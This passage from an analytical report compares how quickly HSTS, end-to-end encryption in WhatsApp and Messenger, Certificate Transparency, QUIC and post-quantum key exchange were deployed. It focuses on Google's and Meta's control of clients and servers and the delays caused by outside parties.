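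Another 66,498 popular sites, including Citibank, Chase and Gmail, redirected visitors to HTTPS but didn't send the HSTS header, even though they had already done most of the work needed to adopt it. Kranch and Bonneau suspected that the sites' developers either didn't know about HSTS or worried about locking out old software.

In April 2017, Amann and colleagues found the HSTS header on 984,000 domains, or 3.5% of those that responded to their much broader scan. About 280,000 of these belonged to customers of one hosting company, Network Solutions, which had apparently switched HSTS on for them without giving them valid certificates. Browsers ignore the header without a valid certificate, so the share of domains with working protection was probably closer to 2.5%.

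The preload list grew from 1,258 entries in 2014 to about 23,500 in 2017. The earlier figure includes 250 entries that only pinned encryption keys and had no HSTS policy, so HSTS entries grew even faster. About 379,000 domains included the word "preload" in their header, which signals consent to be listed, but only about 6,000 of them were on the list. Amann and colleagues suggest that the listing process was slow or that administrators had copied the setting from a tutorial without completing the application.

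### Effort, risk and adoption

The table shows how Amann and colleagues graded six mechanisms for effort and risk, and how many domains used each in 2017.

| Mechanism | Purpose | Effort | Risk of outage | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSV | Prevents forced use of an older TLS version | None | Low | 49.2 million |
| HSTS header | Requires HTTPS after the first visit | Low | Low | 0.9 million |
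| HSTS preloading | Requires HTTPS from the first visit | Medium | Medium | 23,539 |
| Key pinning header | Limits which keys a browser accepts | High | High | 6,616 |
| CAA | Limits which authorities may issue a site's certificates | Medium | Low | 3,057 |
| TLSA | Publishes certificate details in the domain name system | High | Medium | 973 |

Security measures that required little effort and carried little risk were generally widely adopted. The largest gap in adoption was between SCSV, which administrators got automatically with an updated encryption library, and the HSTS header, which they had to switch on. Both carried a low risk of outage, and HSTS was three years older, yet SCSV covered more than fifty times as many domains. Even the little work HSTS required seems to have kept most potential users from adopting it. Amann and colleagues therefore suggested that web server software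 send the header by default.

This is a correlation among a handful of mechanisms, and the researchers assigned the grades themselves. They also point out that the pattern could arise either because administrators weighed the effort and risk and decided against a mechanism, or because they didn't know or care about it. Google's case fits the first explanation better, since the company knew about HSTS.

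The grades also describe a typical site. Amann and colleagues rated HSTS as low effort because an administrator can copy one line from a tutorial, but Google had to repair old services before it could safely add that line. Google's size gave it more to check, although being large had helped Cloudflare turn on TLS 1.3 for many customers at once.

### End-to-end encryption in WhatsApp

TLS protects a message on its way from a phone to the company's server, where the company can read it. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the message so that only the recipients' devices can decrypt it, and the company relays the message without being able to read it.

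Like a new version of TLS, default encryption in Messenger works only if both people's software supports it. If a share *a* of users have updated, and people write to each other at random, both sides are ready in *a*² of conversations. With 90% of users updated, that is 81% of one-to-one chats. If a single outdated app keeps a group chat unencrypted, only about 35% of ten-person groups are ready (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A company that makes everyone's app can raise these shares by forcing people to update.

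WhatsApp introduced encrypted messages in November 2014, according to Android Authority's *WhatsApp encrypts all forms of communication within the app* (2016), a month after Facebook completed its purchase of the company. WhatsApp used the Signal Protocol, which Open Whisper Systems had already built for its own messaging app. The work was finished in April 2016, as moxie0 (2016) reported for Open Whisper Systems in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete*. The encryption covered messages, group chats, attachments and calls on seven phone platforms, for more than a billion monthly users.

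For a while, people with old versions of Messenger could still exchange unencrypted messages. But once an app had detected that a contact could receive encrypted messages, it sent that contact only encrypted ones. The old versions would eventually expire, and new versions would then stop accepting unencrypted messages. Cloudflare had no such way to retire old browsers when it deployed TLS 1.3.

### Messenger from 2016 to 2023

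Facebook brought the same protocol to Messenger in July 2016, but only as an option called Secret Conversations. At first, a secret conversation worked on just one device per person and didn't support videos, GIFs or payments. Facebook's *Messenger Starts Testing End-to-End Encryption with Secret Conversations* (2016) explains that the company made it optional because many people wanted to switch between a phone, a tablet and a computer. Facebook had added support for several devices by May 2017.

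In March 2019, Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a plan to encrypt the company's messaging services. His post, reprinted by ProPublica as *Read Mark Zuckerberg’s Blog Post on His ‘Privacy-Focused Vision’ for Facebook* (2019), acknowledges "real safety concerns to address" before encryption. The expected date then moved repeatedly. In April 2021, Facebook's *Messenger Policy Workshop* (2021) put full encryption in 2022 at the earliest. Later that year, the company, by then renamed Meta, postponed it to 2023. Engadget's *Meta delays full Facebook and Instagram message encryption to 2023* quotes Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, as wanting to "get this right".

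Meta spent much of 2023 running live tests of end-to-end encryption on Messenger. Miranda (2023) explains in *Expanding Features for End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* that the company upgraded randomly chosen conversations in stages to avoid straining its infrastructure or disrupting people's chats. It also rebuilt features such as link previews and chat themes for encrypted chats.

Meta began rolling out default end-to-end encryption in Messenger on 6 December 2023. Crisan (2023), in *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger*, warned that the rollout would take "a number of months" because Messenger had more than a billion users. According to Meta's *Building end-to-end security for Messenger* (2023), the new default applied to personal one-to-one messages, while group chats and Instagram messages were still in testing.

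### Why Messenger was harder than WhatsApp

*Shipping End-to-End Encryption to Billions* (Millican, 2024), a talk to cryptographers by an engineer on the project, described the problem as "(mostly) not about cryptography". Messenger, like webmail, kept message history on its servers, so people could log in with a password from any device or web browser and find all their messages. WhatsApp instead relied on one main phone, which could approve other devices.

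Millican described three properties that Messenger's engineers would have liked to keep, of which they could have only two:

- a person can log in without a cryptographic key;
- messaging works whenever the person is logged in;
- the message history is available whenever messaging works.

A password used to be enough for all three because the server could read the history. With end-to-end encryption, a new device also needs a key to decrypt old messages. Meta designed a storage system called Labyrinth, which keeps encrypted history on its servers, and asked people to set up a recovery method such as a PIN. Many dismissed the request without reading it, and some stopped using Messenger permanently. Millican noted that no quick test could reveal the long-term problems, and that some would take months or years to understand.

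Meta also tried to store messages in a way that hid whose they were, but its engineers then couldn't investigate faults that employees reported, so the engineers put the identifying information back.

Encryption also took away some of the advantage of owning the server, even though Meta still controlled both ends. Normally, if an old app and a new app use different message formats, the server can translate between them. A server that can't read the messages can't do this, so the apps have to be compatible with each other.

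### Child-safety objections

Opponents of the plan argued that encryption meant to protect messages from criminals would also hide child abuse from Meta. In his 2019 post, Zuckerberg himself named child exploitation, terrorism and extortion as likely misuses. Nine days after the launch, WeProtect Global Alliance's *Statement on Meta’s roll out of end-to-end encryption* (2023) urged Meta to reconsider until people better understood the risks to children. The alliance, which works against online child sexual exploitation, expected the change to significantly hinder efforts to detect and report abuse.

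Meta answered with protections that don't require it to read every message. People can limit who may contact them, block others, and report a conversation, which sends the reported messages to Meta. City A.M.'s *Facebook owner says encryption of all messaging services not until 2023* quotes an article in which Davis also said that a review of past cases had found that Meta could still have given the authorities critical information if the services had been encrypted. That finding is relevant to how investigators would manage once they knew of a case, but it doesn't show how many cases would never have come to light, a large part of the alliance's concern.

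Some people had reasons to want encryption sooner. Platformer's *Inside Facebook's encryption conundrum* recounts how subpoenaed Facebook messages led to felony charges against a 17-year-old girl and her mother in an abortion case in Nebraska. Meta announced wider tests of encryption in Messenger soon after the case drew public attention.

Meta attributed the delay to both safety concerns and engineering, and Crisan mentions consultations with governments and outside experts as well as years of technical work. Almost all the public evidence comes from Meta, so it's hard for an outsider to tell how much of the delay each caused.

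### The end of encrypted messages on Instagram

Instagram never made end-to-end encryption the default. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove the option. Its help page, quoted in 9to5Google's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption for Instagram DMs soon*, gave 8 May 2026 as the last day of support. Meta told people to download any encrypted messages they wanted to keep. Since support ended, Instagram messages have had only standard encryption, which lets Meta access their content, as Euronews' *Instagram is dropping end-to-end encrypted chats. This is what is changing* (2026) explains.

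Meta's stated reason was that very few people had turned the feature on. Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram* adds that the company directed those who wanted encryption to WhatsApp. Sifaoui (2026) objects in *Built to fail* that low use was predictable because encryption was only optional and only offered in some regions. This objection is strong, because low use of an option that people have to find and turn on is weak evidence of whether they would want it as the default. Few websites, similarly, used HSTS when administrators had to enable it themselves.

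### Which stage took the time

Measured from the clearest starting point in each case, the three completed rollouts took very different amounts of time.

| Rollout | Start | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp encryption | First encrypted messages, November 2014 | All platforms, April 2016 | 1 year 5 months |
| HSTS on www.google.com | Standard published, November 2012 | Turned on for one day at a time, July 2016 | 3 years 8 months |
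| Default encryption in Messenger | Zuckerberg's announcement, March 2019 | Start of the default, December 2023 | 4 years 9 months |

Most of Google's documented work belongs to the second stage, building and testing. Chrome already supported HSTS before the standard came out, so the third stage was largely complete by then, although the filters in schools and libraries were an outside constraint. Google has not said when it decided to protect www.google.com, so part of the delay may belong to the first stage. The gradual increase in max-age added only months.

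Messenger's rollout spent most of its time in the first two stages. Facebook had offered optional encryption for almost three years before Zuckerberg committed to encrypting messages more widely. The company then spent nearly five years rebuilding the product and addressing safety concerns, and some months more reaching all its users. There was almost no third stage, because the company made the apps on both sides of every conversation and the Signal Protocol already existed.

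WhatsApp had the same owner as Messenger and used the same protocol, but finished its move to default encryption in less than a third of the time. WhatsApp needed less rebuilding, and the work may well have started before Facebook bought it. TLS 1.3 was even easier to adopt in Facebook's apps, because a new version of TLS changes how data travels without changing what the server can do with it.

On Instagram, the obstacle to wider encryption was Meta's own decision. By December 2023, Meta was testing disappearing messages there that used Messenger's encryption technology, and it didn't need another company's agreement to go further. It also didn't need anyone's agreement to withdraw encryption, which it did within about two months of announcing the change.

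## Certificate Transparency and Chrome's power over others

Certificate Transparency is the system of public certificate logs that led Amann and colleagues to remark on Google's position at both ends. Unlike Meta with its messaging apps, Google could not act alone, because the system needed work from the companies that issue certificates, most of which Google did not own. Google got them to do it mainly by making Chrome reject unlogged certificates.

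### Certificates and the DigiNotar attack

A certificate is a signed file that links a domain name to an encryption key. Websites get certificates from certificate authorities, organisations that check whether an applicant controls the domain. Each browser has a trust store, a list of the authorities whose signatures it accepts. During the TLS handshake, the server sends its certificate, and the browser checks that one of these authorities vouches for it.

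A certificate authority can usually issue a certificate for any website, so every site depends on the least careful authority that browsers trust. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a certificate authority, and obtained a certificate for Google's domains, which let them impersonate Google to internet users in Iran. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their trust stores, the first time they had done this to an authority. Google could not have prevented the attack by securing its own servers, because the fault was at another company.

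### How logging works

Google developed Certificate Transparency to expose such certificates, and the IETF published it as an experimental standard in June 2013. agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) describes the usual sequence:

1. The authority prepares a "precertificate" with the details of the certificate it intends to issue. A marker in the file prevents browsers from accepting it as a real certificate.
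2. The authority submits the precertificate to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log.
4. The authority embeds the timestamps in the final certificate and gives it to the website's owner.
5. When a browser connects to the site, it checks that the certificate has timestamps from enough logs that it recognises. If not, it shows an error page.

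Each log stores its certificates in a Merkle tree, a structure in which every node contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the nodes below it. The hash at the top therefore depends on every certificate in the log, and auditors can detect if the operator deletes or alters an old entry. Proving that a log of *n* certificates contains a particular one takes only about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

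Logging lets a domain's owner discover a false certificate and ask the authority to revoke it, though it doesn't stop the authority from issuing one. An attacker can keep a certificate out of the logs, but then it works only in browsers that don't require timestamps. Full protection therefore needs both a logged certificate and a browser that rejects unlogged ones.

In 2018, Chrome's policy required two to five timestamps, depending on the certificate's lifetime and how the site delivered the timestamps. At least one had to come from a log run by Google and one from a log run by someone else, so an attacker would have had to subvert both logs. In 2022, Google's *Chrome CT Policy Update* dropped the requirement that one timestamp come from a Google log.

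### How Google extended the requirement

Websites had little reason to support certificate logging until browsers required it, but requiring it for all certificates at once would have broken much of the web. Google therefore applied the requirement to one group of certificates at a time.

Chrome first required logging for extended-validation certificates, for which the authority also verifies the owner's legal identity. Chrome used to show the owner's name in the address bar for these certificates, and from early 2015 it did so only if they complied with the logging policy. Sites that lost the name still worked. Google had announced the plan in September 2013, but most authorities waited until the month before the deadline to start embedding timestamps. Google also exempted older certificates that were already in a log, which initially kept the name on more than 70% of the affected connections.

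Chrome next applied the requirement to certificates from authorities that had issued certificates improperly. The largest was Symantec, and Chrome blocked sites whose Symantec certificates were issued after 1 June 2016 and did not comply. Some popular sites stopped working in Chrome that autumn because they had accidentally chosen a Symantec option that removed subdomain names from the logged record, and Google did not accept the resulting timestamps.

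From September 2017, any site could use a header called Expect-CT to have Chrome require logging for its certificates. Chrome stored the requirement for a set period, much as it does with HSTS.

In late July 2018, Chrome began requiring logging for all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April of that year. Google had planned to do this in October 2017, a date that *Announcement* (Sleevi, 2016) called "achievable and realistic". Six months later, *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) postponed it to April 2018 so that Google could better support other browsers. The delay also gave log operators, server developers and businesses more time to prepare.

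The authorities mostly cooperated once they had a deadline. Their trade group, the PKI Consortium, welcomed the plan in *Google Certificate Transparency (CT) to Expand to All Certificates Types* (2016). DigiCert, a large authority, started logging all its new public certificates on 1 February 2018, three months early.

### Measuring what broke

Stark, Sleevi and colleagues (2019), in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, studied how the rollout affected users. They combined several kinds of data:

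- usage statistics from Chrome, which had more than two billion installs;
- detailed reports of certificate errors from users who had agreed to send them;
- records from Google's web crawler for three lists of websites, the largest with 1.9 million sites;
- the contents of 36 public logs;
- 75 discussions in Chrome's help forum.

Six of the eight authors worked at Google, so they were judging their employer's project. But no outsider could have obtained most of the data, and some of the results are unflattering.

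In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of HTTPS connections complied with Chrome's policy. If Google had required logging for every certificate at that point, more than a third of connections would have failed. The rule for all authorities covered only new certificates, so it applied to far fewer sites at first. In the week ending 2 September, Chrome required compliance on 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. Only about 0.2% of all connections therefore failed (0.426 × 0.005 ≈ 0.002), including some for images or tracking code that users might not have noticed were missing. The ten sites that caused the most errors had no timestamps, and eight of them were government sites.

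Users clicked through 49.0% of Certificate Transparency warnings in that September week, compared with 28.2% of all certificate warnings that Chrome let them bypass. In 14 of the 75 forum discussions, people had tried another browser or planned to use one. One wrote, "I had to download another browser, which im starting to like." These discussions show that Google risked losing users by acting before other browser makers. They don't show how often the policy itself caused trouble, because many of the complaints came from a 2016 bug that made outdated copies of Chrome reject properly logged sites.

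### Three reasons for the low error rate

Stark and colleagues attribute the wide adoption and low error rate to three features of the design.

The first is that a small number of authorities could do the work for most websites. Site owners got the timestamps with each certificate they bought or renewed. Key pinning left the work to each owner, and Google later decided to remove it from Chrome.

The second is that Google could enforce the policy in stages. Symantec's option for hiding subdomains caused errors in 2016, but they affected only that one authority's customers. Certificate Transparency errors fell from 1.2% of all certificate errors that September to 0.3% by mid-October. If Google had applied the rule to every authority at once, it might have had to deal with many such faults together.

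The third is that browser makers could choose how to enforce the system. If a log failed, Google could stop accepting new timestamps from it while still accepting most of the old ones. This mattered because many sites depended on the same few logs. In February 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites, or 12% of the compliant sites in that group, would have needed new timestamps if Google had disqualified two logs, one run by Google and one by Symantec.

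These features explain why the rollout caused little damage, but they explain less well why certificate authorities took part. The authorities could have embedded timestamps from 2013, but most waited until Chrome penalised certificates without them. Stark and colleagues themselves doubt that the system would have spread without large sponsors such as Google and Cloudflare.

### Leverage over companies Google did not own

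The crawler records suggest why sites had adopted Certificate Transparency by January 2018. The table shows the share of compliant sites in each list that fell into each category. A site can belong to more than one category.

| Sites | Extended validation | Symantec | GlobalSign | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 most popular | 13.4% | 26.8% | 10.3% | 42.4% |
| 1.9 million visited by Chrome users | 15.8% | 37.7% | 12.3% | 26.6% |
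| 459,000 from the HTTP Archive project | 15.9% | 30.8% | 9.4% | 42.5% |

The first three categories reflect pressure from Chrome. GlobalSign, another authority, had started embedding timestamps in all its certificates in late 2017 because it expected the general requirement. Cloudflare logged its customers' certificates even though no browser required this for most of them, so again a company that owned only servers contributed a great deal.

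In their April 2017 scan, Amann and colleagues found that Symantec's brands had issued 67.16% of all certificates with embedded timestamps. They thought this was probably because Google required Symantec to log all its certificates. Few other authorities seemed interested in logging at the time.

In traffic from the University of California, Berkeley, most connections with timestamps went to servers that Google probably did not own. Google's main sites sent their timestamps during the TLS handshake instead of embedding them in certificates. Only 27,800 of the 7 million domains with timestamps used that method. These domains were popular and received about 32% of the connections with timestamps in the Berkeley traffic, but that share also includes other companies, such as Snapchat and Amazon.

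Google could pressure other companies mainly because Chrome could refuse to connect to their websites. It had no such leverage with TLS 1.3, because a site that stayed on TLS 1.2 kept its visitors. Under the 2018 rule, a site with a new, unlogged certificate lost some of its Chrome visitors until it got a compliant one. Google's developer guide, *Certificate Transparency*, advised owners of such sites to contact their certificate authority's sales or support team. Google thus put pressure on site owners, who in turn put pressure on the authorities.

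A simple model shows why this depends on market share. Suppose a browser brings a site a share *m* of its visitors, and a share *b* of those visitors click through the warning. Ignoring people who switch browsers, the site loses

*m* × (1 − *b*)

of its visitors. With *b* at 0.49, the rate that Stark and colleagues measured, a browser with 60% of the visitors would cost the site about 31% of its traffic. A browser with 5% would cost it less than 3%, which an authority's customers might tolerate.

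Chrome's market power at one end differs from owning both ends. A company that owns both can change its own traffic without asking anyone, while a company with a popular client can also change traffic to servers it doesn't own, if it is willing to break some connections. Chrome could have rejected unlogged certificates even if Google had run no websites. With only websites, Google could have logged its own certificates, as Cloudflare did for its customers, but it could not have made Symantec do the same.

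Owning popular websites probably still mattered in the first stage of the rollout, the decision to act. The false DigiNotar certificate was for Google's domains, so the company had an unusually direct reason to want better oversight of certificate authorities. Google also ran many of the logs, which helped build the system, but owning logs is different from controlling the client and the server.

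### When each browser followed

Even with this leverage, Google took five years to move from the standard to general enforcement on desktop computers. Chrome could already check timestamps in early 2015, so most of the remaining three and a half years went into the third stage, coordinating with outside parties.

| Browser | General enforcement | Time since the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on desktop | July 2018 | 5 years 1 month |
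| Safari | December 2018 | 5 years 6 months |
| Edge | Probably 2019 or 2020 | About 6 to 7 years |
| Chrome for all Android users | Early 2022 | Nearly 9 years |
| Firefox on desktop | February 2025 | 11 years 8 months |

Apple announced in June 2018 that it would require timestamps for certificates issued after 15 October (Spann and Basile, 2018, *Apple Program Updates*). The check arrived with macOS 10.14.2, according to Ntiva's *IMPORTANT Apple New Certificate Transparency Policy*, and covered apps as well as Safari (DigiCert, *Apple Announces Certificate Transparency Requirement*). Apple moved quickly even though it had no web business like Google's, but certificate authorities had already done most of the work to meet Chrome's requirement.

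Microsoft had announced no plans to enforce Certificate Transparency in its original Edge browser, which it later rebuilt on Chromium. Microsoft's *Disable Certificate Transparency enforcement for a list of legacy certificate authorities (obsolete)* lists a setting for exemptions as available from version 77, an early release of the rebuilt browser. The date enforcement began is uncertain, and enforcement may not have been continuous. In October 2023, a user replying to venug (2023), in *Does Edge have a Certificate Transparency (CT) or CT Log policy?*, reported that Edge had stopped enforcing the requirement.

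Google was slower to enforce the policy on Android, its own phone system, than on other companies' desktop systems. Chrome enforced it for only some Android users until version 99, according to release notes quoted in HTTP Toolkit's *Android Chrome 99 expands Certificate Transparency, breaking all MitM dev tools*.

Mozilla had an experimental version in Firefox by 2017, but performance problems kept it switched off, and its developers questioned whether the security benefit justified the work. When Firefox enforced the policy, Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, told website operators that sites that worked in Chrome and Safari should need no changes. Mozilla no longer needed leverage over the authorities. But for more than six years, an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate, which Chrome would have rejected, against Firefox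 users.

### Apps that copied Chrome's log list

Google publishes a list of the logs that Chrome recognises, so that authorities know where to submit certificates and monitors know where to look. Firefox and Edge also take their lists from it. Android had no built-in support for Certificate Transparency until Android 16 in 2025, so some developers added an open-source library that downloaded Chrome's list whenever their app started. Google had not intended the list to be used this way, and one person maintained the library in his spare time.

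This dependence first caused trouble when Google changed the list's format. Google announced the change in November 2021 and planned to stop publishing the old version in October 2022. The transition broke Android apps, and Google reversed it in February 2023, according to Vumetric's *Google's big security cert log overhaul broke Android apps* (2023).

On 21 June 2025, a much smaller change did more damage. Google added a log operator that did not yet have any logs, and the library could not handle the empty entry. Jeffrey (2025) alerted a public mailing list in *Recent change in log list v3 broke log list parsing*, and other developers soon reported there that their apps had stopped working. About five and a half hours later, Google had added a fake log to fill the gap. *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025), a talk by an engineering manager on the Chrome team, put the number of affected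 users in the tens of millions. The apps, which included those of McDonald's, UPS and several banks, crashed as soon as people opened them.

The library caused the same kind of problem as the middleboxes that delayed TLS 1.3, because it relied on details that Google expected to be able to change. Google owned Chrome, Android and the list, but it could not update the apps, and neither could some developers. *CT V2 log list issue, VERY URGENT* (方, 2026) described business devices whose apps came preinstalled in a part of the system that ordinary updates could not reach.

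To address this, Google chose to separate these apps from Chrome gradually, as it explained in *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists*. It stopped adding new logs to the lists that the libraries receive. For apps that could not be updated in time, it offered two imitation logs and published their private keys, so anyone could create timestamps the old apps would accept. These timestamps keep an app running but provide no security. Google also planned to deliberately break the remaining apps for up to four hours at a time between July and November 2026, to warn developers it could not otherwise reach.

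It promised to keep serving the frozen lists until at least July 2027. That is more than five and a half years after Google announced the new list format, longer than it took to get from the original standard to enforcement in Chrome.

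## QUIC and post-quantum key exchange between Chrome and Google

Unlike Certificate Transparency, QUIC required almost no work from companies Google did not own. Google wrote this encrypted transport protocol, added it to Chrome in June 2013, put it in its own apps, and ran it on the servers behind Search and YouTube for more than three years before the IETF began to standardize it. QUIC's main purpose was speed, so it is better evidence of what owning both ends makes possible than of how companies treat safety.

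Google also used Chrome and its own servers to test key exchange that should resist quantum computers. The purpose was security, and almost eight years passed between the first trial and Chrome enabling this kind of key exchange by default.

### How QUIC works

Web traffic has traditionally travelled over TCP, a protocol that delivers data in order and resends whatever gets lost. TCP is usually part of the operating system, so a change reaches people only when they upgrade their phone or computer. Its headers are unencrypted, so it also has the middlebox problem that delayed TLS 1.3. Langley, Riddoch and colleagues (2017) write in *The QUIC Transport Protocol* that even simple changes to TCP can take more than a decade to spread.

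QUIC moves these functions into the application, so Chrome's version of QUIC updates whenever Chrome does. Its packets travel over UDP, a simpler protocol that most networks already let through, and most of each packet's header is encrypted to keep middleboxes from depending on its contents. TCP and TLS 1.2 together need three round trips before the client can send data, but a QUIC client that remembers the server from an earlier visit can send data immediately. About 88% of desktop connections did so.

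On a first visit, Chrome connects over TCP, and the server indicates in its reply that it supports QUIC. For later requests, Chrome tries both protocols and gives QUIC a head start of up to 300 milliseconds. If a firewall blocks QUIC, Chrome uses the TCP connection.

### The experiment system

Langley and colleagues, who all worked on QUIC at Google, describe how the company tested changes on live traffic:

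1. Chrome assigned each copy of the browser at random to an experiment, such as using QUIC or staying on TCP.
2. Browsers whose users had agreed to share statistics reported their measurements along with a list of the experiments they were in.
3. Google's servers recorded the performance of the same connections, and a central system combined this with data from services such as Search.
4. Engineers compared the groups and decided whether to extend the experiment.
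5. If something went wrong, they could disable the experiment in Chrome or turn the feature off on any server.

Random assignment meant that differences between the groups were probably due to the protocol. The QUIC group also included people whose QUIC connections had failed, so the failures counted against the new protocol. In tests from December 2016 and January 2017, QUIC reduced the average time to load search results by 8.0% on desktop computers and 3.6% on phones. YouTube videos spent 18.0% less time paused for loading on desktop computers and 15.3% less on phones.

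Owning both ends helped Google most in the third step. A browser maker can count failed connections without owning a website, as Mozilla did for TLS 1.3. Google could also measure whether a small change to a packet made people wait less for a video.

Google also used the system to settle minor design questions. To choose a packet size, it tested sizes from 1,200 to 1,500 bytes in five-byte steps, each on about 25,000 copies of Chrome. Many more clients failed to reach the servers with packets above 1,450 bytes, so Google chose 1,350. In another experiment, Google sent extra packets that a receiver could use to reconstruct a lost one. This made videos start later and pause more often, and Google removed the feature in early 2016.

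### The rises and falls in QUIC traffic

At first, Chrome users had to turn QUIC on with a command-line option, so hardly anyone outside the development team used it. In early 2014, Google enabled it for less than 0.025% of users. By January 2017, almost all users of Chrome and the Android YouTube app had it, except for a few percent whom Google kept on TCP for comparison. The rollout took three and a half years even though Google owned both ends. Part of the work was making QUIC more efficient. Serving YouTube over QUIC initially took about 3.5 times as much processing power as serving it over TCP and TLS. Google reduced this to about twice as much, which allowed it to carry more traffic over QUIC.

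In December 2015, Google discovered a bug in the QUIC client that could, in very rare cases, send a request unencrypted. Google turned QUIC off on all its servers, and browsers went back to TCP. The shutdown required changing only the servers, but the bug had to be fixed on users' devices, and Google restored QUIC in February 2016 as corrected clients reached them.

Some faults were hard to fix even with monitoring. From July 2015, a configuration bug and changes to Google's servers caused many clients in the experiment to gradually stop using QUIC, and the problem lasted about five months.

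The largest rise came in September 2016, when the YouTube app began using QUIC and the protocol's share of Google's outgoing traffic went from 15% to over 30%. Google reported in 2017 slides for the IETF that the share was 35%, or about 7% of all internet traffic. The IETF did not form a QUIC working group until October 2016, and it published its own version of the protocol in May 2021.

Google had reached version 35 of QUIC by December 2016, or about one new version every five weeks if the numbering started at launch and had no gaps. A client proposes a version in its first packet, and the connection takes an extra round trip if the server doesn't support that version. Google therefore had a reason to update its servers at least as fast as its browser.

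QUIC still failed on some networks that Google did not own. In November 2016, 4.4% of the video clients that tried QUIC could not use it, mostly because of corporate firewalls. In October, Google had changed a single bit in the packet header. After the change, one brand of firewall that had been blocking QUIC completely let the first packets through and dropped the rest. Chrome treated the connection as working, so it did not fall back to TCP. Google reversed the change, and the firewall's maker fixed its product over the following month.

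### Post-quantum key exchange

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". The traffic is vulnerable because of the key exchange, the part of the TLS handshake in which client and server agree on a secret key. A quantum computer that powerful could break X25519, the usual key exchange method.

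Most companies have added a post-quantum method to X25519 instead of replacing it. An attacker then has to break both, so the connection is no less secure than before even if the new method turns out to be weak. The main drawback is size, as the client's part of the exchange grows from 32 bytes to 1,216. As with a new version of TLS, both sides must support the combined method, or they use the old one.

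### Google's trials and Chrome's default

The first trial began in July 2016. Google's *Experimenting with Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2016) announced that a small fraction of connections between desktop Chrome and Google's servers would combine X25519 with a method called New Hope. The company said it would end the trial within two years because it did not want New Hope to become a de facto standard.

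*CECPQ1 results* (2016), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, reported that connections took one millisecond longer at the median and about 150 milliseconds longer for the slowest 1%. Nobody had reported any faults. Langley thought Google could deploy New Hope quickly if necessary, but Google turned it off and left the choice of a permanent method to a "more multilateral approach". The US standards institute NIST was starting a public competition that would take eight years.

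Google began testing again before the competition finished. In ImperialViolet's *CECPQ2* (2018), Langley cited the trouble with TLS 1.3 as a reason to start early. If nobody sent larger messages until NIST had chosen a standard, network equipment might by then be unable to handle them. He also described a drawback of Google's decision to delay TLS 1.3 on its servers, which was meant to make the change easier for browsers. In the meantime, other companies had released faulty clients that Google's servers now had to accommodate.

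Cloudflare ran the servers for the next trial, and Chrome was the client. Cloudflare's *The TLS Post-Quantum Experiment* reports 270,000 records from one 13-day phase. A small but significant fraction of connections failed because some middleboxes and servers were built on the assumption that the ClientHello would fit in a single packet. The 2016 trial could not have revealed this, since it used TLS 1.2, in which the client sends its key in a later message. In 2022, researchers completely broke SIKE, one of the two methods in the joint trial, which gave a different reason for caution.

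Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) estimates that Chrome would probably have rolled out post-quantum key exchange five years earlier without these compatibility faults. That estimate may be too high, because NIST did not select Kyber, the method Chrome eventually adopted, until 2022. An earlier rollout would have used a method Google later had to replace.

Chrome enabled Kyber for 10% of desktop users in November 2023 and planned to make it the default in Chrome 124. Adrian (2024) told other Chromium developers in *Intent to Ship* that Kyber lengthened handshakes by 4–6%, which desktop users would hardly notice. On Android, pages loaded measurably more slowly, so Google waited until November 2024 to enable it there. Google had already worked with companies such as Vercel, Zscaler and PayPal to fix incompatible products. According to Google's *Advancing Our Amazing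 Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography*, the desktop rollout still exposed old bugs in several middleboxes, and administrators could temporarily turn Kyber off.

NIST published the final standard as ML-KEM in August 2024, with small changes that made it incompatible with Kyber. Facebook had avoided a similar problem with its private versions of TLS 1.3, but Chrome had to keep working with servers across the web. Sending keys for both Kyber and ML-KEM would have made Chrome's messages too large. Google's *A new path for Kyber on the web* (2024) explains that the company delayed the switch until Chrome 131 so that server operators could update first.

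### Cloudflare and Meta

Cloudflare enabled post-quantum key exchange for nearly all its customers' websites in October 2022. Google did the same on most of its own servers in 2023, although it had begun testing in 2016. When Chrome turned on Kyber, it therefore protected connections to Cloudflare's customers as well as to Google, so owning the browser gave Google's sites no lead.

Meta started with traffic between its own servers, first between data centres and then inside them. It gave priority to systems that were vulnerable to recording and "where we control both endpoints", because it could change those without depending on anyone else (Meta, 2024). By May 2024, three months before NIST published the standard, most communication between its internal services used post-quantum key exchange. Kyber's keys sometimes made the first message too large for one packet, which added a round trip,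 so Meta used a smaller, less secure variant for the affected traffic. It also found and fixed a bug in an open-source library that was crashing one team's programs.

For public traffic, Meta said it was waiting for industry standards and support from the major browsers. Cloudflare had by then offered the protection for 19 months, so a company could evidently prepare its servers without waiting. In April 2026, Meta (2026) said it had covered "significant portions of our internal traffic" and listed standards, hardware and reliable software among its outside dependencies. Neither post gives a figure for connections between Meta's phone apps and its servers, although Meta also owns both ends of those connections.

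Cloudflare's internal connections show how much work an upgrade can take even when no other company is involved. In 2023, Cloudflare asked every engineering team to pause its work, check its connections and upgrade them. Cloudflare calls this by far its biggest post-quantum project, although most upgrades were simple and many teams found that routine software updates had already upgraded their connections. Cloudflare didn't upgrade the connection between its network and WARP, its app for protecting a device's traffic, until September 2025, almost three years after it upgraded its customers' websites.

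### How many connections and servers are protected

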